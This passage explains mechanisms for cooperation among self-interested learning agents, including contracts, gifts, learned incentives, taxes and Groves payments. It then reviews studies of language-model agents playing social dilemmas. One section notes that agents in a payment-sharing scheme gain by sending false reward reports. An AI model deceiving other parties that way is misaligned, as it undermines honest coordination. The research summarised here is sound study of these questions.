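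The proposer takes the whole gain from the contract. In the donation game, A can propose the contract with f = 1.5 and add a fee of 2, which B pays to A on signing. Both then cooperate, and A gets 4 while B gets 0. B accepts because it would also get 0 without the contract. This outcome has the highest total reward, but it is as unequal as it can be without making B worse off than under mutual defection.

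A designer could limit the fee, and with no fee each player gets 2. But Christoffersen and colleagues note that limiting transfers may reduce the total in other games, since some useful contracts require large payments. Letting more than one agent propose doesn't solve the problem either. They show that this can produce inefficient equilibria, because an agent may use its own proposal to improve its payoff from later rejecting another agent's.

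They tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** A defector pays an agreed amount to the others.
- **Public goods.** Agents pay in proportion to how little they contribute.
- **Harvest.** An agent pays the others when it picks an apple that has few other apples nearby.
- ***Cleanup*.** The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes.
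- **Emergency Merge.** An ambulance loses 100 for every step it is delayed, while the cars in front lose only 1. The ambulance offers to pay cars for letting it pass.

The agents chose the size of the payment, but the researchers decided what it would depend on. This helped the agents substantially, because in a new environment someone would first have to work out which behaviour to pay for.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest total reward at every group size. Ordinary learning worked less well in the larger *Cleanup* games, apparently because the agents proposed contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. The agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept while their play under each contract stayed fixed.

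With this method, agents in the three more complex games generally did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose every agent's actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate learners did best because the agents had so much space that they rarely got in each other's way. The number of joint actions the controller has to search grows exponentially with the number of agents, so agents that beat it haven't necessarily found the best possible outcome.

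### Gifts and learned incentives

Gifting lets an agent give some of its reward to another at any step, without a prior agreement. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup studied it in learning agents in 2020. Yang, Li and colleagues report in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) that gifting can improve cooperation during some phases of training. But Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria. In a donation game played once, for example, A gains nothing by giving B a gift after B has cooperated, so a self-interested A keeps its reward and B has no reason to expect a gift. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and *Cleanup*, agents that could give gifts reached a much lower total reward than agents with contracts.

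Gifting is also hard to learn. Yang and colleagues consider a two-player version of the Escape Room game in which only one agent has to pull the lever. A gift of 2 would more than make up for the 1 that agent loses by pulling it. But the recipient needs many updates to learn this, usually over several episodes. An ordinary learner counts only the rewards it gets within an episode, so the giver's updates reflect the loss from its gift but not the benefit.

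Their solution gives each agent an incentive function, a neural network that decides how much to pay the others for what they do. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play, and each updates its policy using its game reward plus the payments it received.
2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second round of play, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

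This resembles opponent shaping, but the agent influences its partner's learning through payments rather than its own moves. In the donation game, both gain if A pays B between 1 and 3 more for cooperating than for defecting.

Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without memory if they can calculate the effect of each update exactly. In experiments, the agents consistently found the best outcome in *Escape Room* and divided the work almost optimally in *Cleanup*. The method needs a model of how the other agents learn. An agent can estimate this model from their behaviour if it can also observe or estimate what they see and the rewards they get.

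The payments aren't necessarily transfers, in which the giver would lose as much reward as the recipient gains. The designer chooses how much to charge the giver, and the charge affects only the giver's incentive function, not the reward that trains its policy. If the charge is less than the payment, the agents can motivate each other with reward that nobody gave up.

### Payments that adjust to the stakes

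A payment that is large enough to deter defection in one game may be too small in another. If we multiply all the donation game's rewards by 10, an agent gives up 10 by cooperating, so a contract with f = 1.5 no longer deters defection. A payment of 3, the cap Yang and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma, would also be too small.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents payments that adjust automatically. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

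If both players of the donation game cooperate, the difference between their rewards is zero. If A repeatedly defects while B cooperates, A reports 3 and B replies with −1 − 3 = −4. A ends up with −1 and B with 3, so they have swapped rewards. This has the same effect as a contract with f = 4, and cooperation is again dominant. If the rewards are 10 times as large, the payment rises from 4 to 40.

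Altmann and colleagues compared their method with several others in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of the Coin Game, and an orchard with 12 agents. With fixed rewards, a method called MATE did about as well as theirs. MATE's agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which in the donation game must be at least 1 for cooperation to be each player's best choice. When they changed the size of the rewards during training, MATE mostly lost its advantage, and in some cases it did worse than ordinary learning. Yang and colleagues' method also became less cooperative, except in the Coin Game with four agents. Altmann and colleagues' agents kept cooperating, apart from short dips when the rewards were close to zero.

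The weakness is that the agents must report honestly. Suppose both players cooperate, but B falsely reports an average reward of −8. A has reported 2, so the difference is −10, which leaves A with −8 and gives B 12. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. If the payments are real, a self-interested agent has an incentive to send false replies.

### Enforcement, detection and transferable reward

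A contract needs a way to ensure that the agents pay. After defecting in a single donation game, a self-interested player would rather keep its 3 than hand over 1.5. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this by building the transfers into the agents' rewards, so an agent can't break a contract. Outside a simulation, the players could each deposit 1.5 with a third party before they play and lose the deposit if they defect alone.

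Someone also has to observe who defected. Suppose a monitor reports each defection with probability q and wrongly reports a cooperator with probability w. Every player it reports pays F to the other. Defecting then increases a player's expected payment by (q − w)F, so cooperation is dominant if

(q − w)F > 1.

If the monitor catches half of all defections and wrongly accuses cooperators 10% of the time, F must be above 2.5. If it catches a tenth of defections and never makes false accusations, F must be above 10, and a player with less than 10 to lose can't make a credible commitment. False accusations move reward from one player to the other without reducing the total, whereas under grim trigger a false accusation ends cooperation.

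Payments also require something that both agents value. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that has sentimental value only for its owner. Suppose a payment is worth only half as much to the recipient as to the payer. The contract for the donation game still works if f is above 2, and this loss doesn't matter because nobody has to pay in equilibrium. In *Clean Up*, the apple pickers have to keep paying the cleaner, so the group would lose half the value of every payment.

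### Taxes equal to the harm done

A designer with authority over the agents can impose payments without their consent. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing people by the amount of harm they cause others. In the donation game, a player who defects deprives the other of 3, so the tax on defecting is 3. Defecting against a cooperator then gives 0 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector gives −3 instead of 0, so both players cooperate.

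Any tax above 1 would also make them cooperate, but with a tax of 3 the designer doesn't need to know what cooperation costs. If helping costs A 5 on a particular day, A's help would lower the total by 2. With a tax of 3, A defects and pays the tax, which is better for the group. A larger tax, such as 10, would make A help anyway.

Drivers in Pigou's network have the shortest average travel time when they split evenly between the two roads. At that split, one more driver on the narrow road would delay the others by a total of half an hour. A toll worth half an hour makes the narrow road no better than the wide one, so drivers have no reason to crowd onto it. The toll saves drivers an average of 15 minutes of travel, but they also pay an average of 15 minutes' worth in tolls, so they benefit only if they get the revenue back.

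A tax can also cover harm to people outside the game, such as a seller's customers. A contract between the sellers would ignore them.

The designer may not know how much harm an action causes, and agents may lie about it. In 1973, the economist Theodore Groves described payments that make honest reporting each agent's best strategy. The designer asks all agents how much they value each possible outcome and chooses the one with the highest reported total. Each agent then receives a payment equal to the value the others reported for that outcome, adjusted by an amount that doesn't depend on its own report. Apart from this adjustment, the agent's reward plus its payment equals the group's total, so it wants the designer to choose the best outcome and gains nothing by lying. The agent has the same incentive as under a team reward, but still cares only about what it receives.

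Suppose only A can help, at a cost of 1, and its help is worth 3 to B. If both report this truthfully and the designer makes no adjustment, A receives 3 and B pays 1. Each gains 2, but the designer pays out 2 more than it collects. Adjustments can reduce this deficit, but none can balance the budget for every possible cost and benefit. The method also assumes that agents value payments in the same units as their rewards, and it can fail if two agents coordinate their lies.

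Mguni and colleagues find incentives by trial and error instead. Their program simulates self-interested agents, trains them until they reach an equilibrium, measures the result, and tries a different set of tolls or subsidies. The designer can require that the scheme pay out no more than it collects. They applied the method to a simulation with 2,000 agents and to a model of traffic in part of London. Their guarantees cover only potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its policy, and they assume the designer has a good model of what the agents want.

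### When more cooperation lowers welfare

An institution that pays for cooperation can spend more than the cooperation is worth. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* studies this in a population of N players who play the donation game with each other and tend to copy those who do better. The institution spends θ on each cooperator, which raises the cooperator's reward by aθ. If a is below 1, some of the money does not reach the cooperator.

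New behaviour appears rarely, so nearly always either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. In the long run, the odds of cooperation are

exp[ β(N − 1)(aθ − c − b/(N − 1)) ],

where β measures how strongly players favour behaviour that earns more. More spending always increases cooperation. But each cooperator adds only b − c − (1 − a)θ to welfare after the institution's costs, and this falls as θ rises if a is below 1.

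The table shows the result for b = 3, c = 1, N = 11, β = 1 and a = 0.5. Welfare is the long-run average per player, net of the institution's spending. In the last column, the institution instead spends θ on punishing each defector, which lowers the defector's reward by θ/2.

| Spending per targeted player (θ) | Cooperation | Net welfare with rewards | Net welfare with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
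| 2.6 | 50% | 0.35 | −0.95 |
| 2.9 | 82% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 3.2 | 95% | 0.38 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.99 |
| 5 | almost 100% | −0.50 | 2.00 |

Rewards produce the most welfare when about four-fifths of players cooperate. Raising θ to 4 makes cooperation almost universal, but the institution's losses then cancel the whole benefit. With punishment, welfare keeps rising, because an institution that punishes defectors pays almost nothing once everyone cooperates. But weak punishment produces less welfare than none, because at θ = 2.6 half the population still defects on average, and both the institution's spending and the harm to defectors count as losses.

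The analysis instead adds up welfare only while cooperators and defectors coexist. By this measure, rewards have a single best size even when a = 1 and no money is lost. But each cooperator then adds the same amount to welfare whatever the institution spends. The measure falls at high spending only because the population reaches full cooperation sooner, after which the benefits of cooperation are no longer counted. The long-run average rises with cooperation when a = 1, so the case for limiting rewards depends on their being costly to deliver.

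## Language-model agents told to maximise their own payoff

Contracts, mediators and repeated play can all give a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate. Researchers can compare these mechanisms directly using language models, because the same model can play any game described in words. Training language models on their own reward led them to play greedily, but a model that is only told to maximise its own points may pursue that goal badly or only in part.

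### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tells six agents to maximise their total points. The agents are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before answering. The instructions give the actions neutral labels and don't name the games. There are four:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to each.
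- **Public goods.** Each of three players can put 1 into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less than it. Each player therefore gains by naming 1 less than its partner, until both name 2.
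- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A partner that keeps the returns from a full investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The agents played each game once, and then again under each mechanism. With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent record. An extended version of the record also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design.

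In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
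| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every agent except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal numbers of all six agents. They repeatedly increased the share of agents with higher payoffs, so the less successful ones became rare, but no agent changed its behaviour. Without a mechanism, this drove out the most cooperative agent. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured agents that cooperated well with each other. The scores near 1 therefore show that some of these agents can sustain almost full cooperation, but they don't show that a mixed group would.

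Contracts include payments, so their averages also hide large differences between agents. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude scored only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared once agents that occasionally defected became rare.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

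Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts and repetition can all support cooperation, and that reputation can too if another round is likely enough. In each case the cooperative equilibrium is subgame perfect, and the proof uses a version of grim trigger.

For reputation, the theorem also requires a long and detailed record. To tell punishment from unprovoked defection, an agent needs to know about its partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on. If agents see only part of this record, the proof guarantees a Nash equilibrium, but the threats that sustain it may not be credible, as with image scoring.

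The experiment's 0.8 chance of another round was high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in all four games. The minimum is 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, but some mechanisms make the cooperative equilibrium easier to find. A well-designed contract makes cooperation dominant, so an agent that has signed one doesn't have to predict what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case, and in the public goods game 94% did. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough. Mediators did slightly worse on average, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen.

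Repetition and reputation require agents to judge one another in every round. Under reputation, 58% of the agents' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others would do. The agents usually defected against a partner that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record, so an agent gained little by building a good reputation. The extended record, which the theorem requires, made the results worse.

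The explanations suggest that the agents adopted the goal in their instructions. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the explanations, and the most common reasons were the agent's own payoff and equilibrium play. A model's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice, but here the explanations and choices largely agree.

### Whether the models discount the future

If the models maximised a discounted return, they should cooperate more when another round is more likely. Tewolde and colleagues varied the probability of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the rates of cooperation, with later rounds weighted less.

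| Mechanism | Probability 0.7 | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 86% | 77% | 84% |
| Reputation | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| Reputation, extended record | 47% | 36% | 41% |

With repetition, the probability of another round made little difference. This is only weak evidence against discounting, because all three probabilities are above 0.5, the point at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium. It is some evidence, because a higher probability should still make cooperation more attractive. A player choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection needs to be 43% sure that its partner will play grim trigger when the probability is 0.7, but only 11% sure when it is 0.9. Experienced human players do cooperate more as another round becomes more likely. A better test would include probabilities below 0.5, where a self-interested agent should defect.

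The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with the theory, because cooperation was highest when the future mattered least. The scoring may explain part of this. The agents played a fixed 15 rounds, and the researchers weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first three rounds get about two-thirds of the total weight when the chance of continuing after each round is 0.7, but only about a third when it is 0.9. If cooperation declines over a game, the same behaviour therefore gets a higher score at 0.7. A decline is plausible, since the agents cooperated most with partners that had no record yet.

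Models respond to whether there will be future rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition raised cooperation from 10% to 77%. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that models given identical records of past play chose differently depending on whether the instructions described a final round or possible future rounds. The evidence that models adjust to how likely future rounds are, as a discount factor requires, is much weaker.

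### Differences between providers

A much larger comparison seems to contradict the finding that recent models defect without a mechanism. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In ten cooperation games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%, although both almost always defected in *CoopEval*'s single games.

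Both studies tested these two models, so a difference in models can't explain this. But Affonso's games were repeated, most of them for ten rounds, and the instructions announced the length. In *CoopEval*, too, cooperation was common when the prisoner's dilemma was repeated. Affonso's instructions also described the rules and payoffs without telling the model to maximise its own points.

The last round helps separate the two explanations, because no later round can reward cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates for five of the models, including how often each cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected.

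| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Against tit-for-tat, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while its partner could still reciprocate and then defected, as a self-interested player should. Repetition is enough to explain its cooperation. The two Claude models often cooperated even in the last round, so the missing instruction probably mattered for them as well.

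The last two columns show the incentive each model gives its partner to cooperate. In the donation game at γ = 0.9, a self-interested partner will cooperate only if the two columns differ by at least 37 percentage points. The first four models easily exceed this threshold. For GPT-5 Nano the difference is about 1 point, so its partner should defect.

Affonso concludes that the provider is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, but it is a poor guide for OpenAI's and Google's models. OpenAI's cooperated between 1.5% and 54% of the time and Google's between 8% and 57%, while Anthropic's four larger models all fell between 69% and 71.5%. Rates also changed between generations, falling from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash series. An owner who upgrades an agent therefore can't assume that it will cooperate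 as often as before.

The 48-fold figure compares models that faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, once each, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is so small. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the difference would have been 24-fold.

### Reputation and strategy in reasoning models

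De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) controlled the partner's behaviour more closely in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Before the game, each model read that its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner then followed either an extortion strategy or a generous one that often forgave defection.

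The partner's strategy mattered most. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortioners. Reputation had a smaller effect, with 62% cooperation when it was good and about 42% when it was bad. The partners' virtual faces, which showed emotions, made no overall difference.

The best response to an extortioner with a fixed strategy is to give in, so a model that had worked this out would be expected to cooperate more often against extortioners than these models did. But the models had no information showing that their partner would never adapt, and their explanations often described defection as tit-for-tat.

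In the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good. A player interested only in its own payoff would defect in the last round whatever the partner's reputation, so only GPT-5.2 behaved as premise 1 predicts.

Agents sometimes fail to maximise their payoff for reasons other than concern for others. De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is better for a player whatever its partner does. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time, so they lost points without helping anyone. The newer models always cooperated. Reasoning before they answer may not be the only cause, because they differ from the older models in many other ways.

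### Longer histories

Agents need some memory to reciprocate, but more memory can reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The models were told to aim for long-term reward, were told that another round would follow with probability 0.99, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation was usually highest when they saw five rounds or fewer. It fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

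One explanation is that agents shown a longer record continue to see old defections for longer. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time while they can see a defection, and always cooperate when they can't. If they see only the last two rounds, the chance that the next two are free of defection is 1 in 16, but if they see the last ten, the chance that the next ten are free of defection is less than one in a million.

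Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history or its length caused the decline in cooperation. When they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so length alone can't explain the decline. Removing the models' written reasoning often made the decline smaller.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. This suggests models cooperate more if they reason about the future, but 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

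In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues traced the effect to the training that models receive after their initial training on text. They compared seven model families at three stages of training. Extending the visible history from 2 to 40 rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models with only the initial training, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

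The test included a three-player donation game. With 40 rounds visible, the original models cooperated about 54% of the time and the fully trained ones about 10%. The trained models mostly defected even though cooperation was an equilibrium. Grim trigger could sustain cooperation if the probability of another round was above a threshold, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.91 depending on the payoffs, and the instructions gave a probability of 0.99. But the original models' rate was close to what random choice would produce and hardly changed with the payoffs, so they may not have understood the game well enough to cooperate deliberately.

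### Contributing with nothing to gain

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, under different stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than its target of 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. Each player keeps 20 if they all contribute equally to reach the target, and an average of 40(1 − p) if no one contributes. The group therefore does better by reaching the target only if p is above 1/2.

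Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them units. The basic instructions stated no goal and said that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording didn't change the pattern.

Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Several models correctly identified the better-paying strategy at each level of risk when the researchers asked separately, but they didn't follow it when playing, and their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

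Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, it reaches the target without the model's help. A self-interested player should contribute nothing in both cases, but no model did so consistently. The researchers varied the instructions only in games between copies of one model, so the models might have done better with scripted partners if their goal had been stated clearly.

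Finally, they simulated what happens when agents copy those that earn more. Within one group, all players face the same risk, so whoever contributes least always earns most. In a population of six agents, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high. *CoopEval*'s simulation assumes a very large population, so its finding that selection increases cooperation may not hold for a small group of agents that compete with one another.
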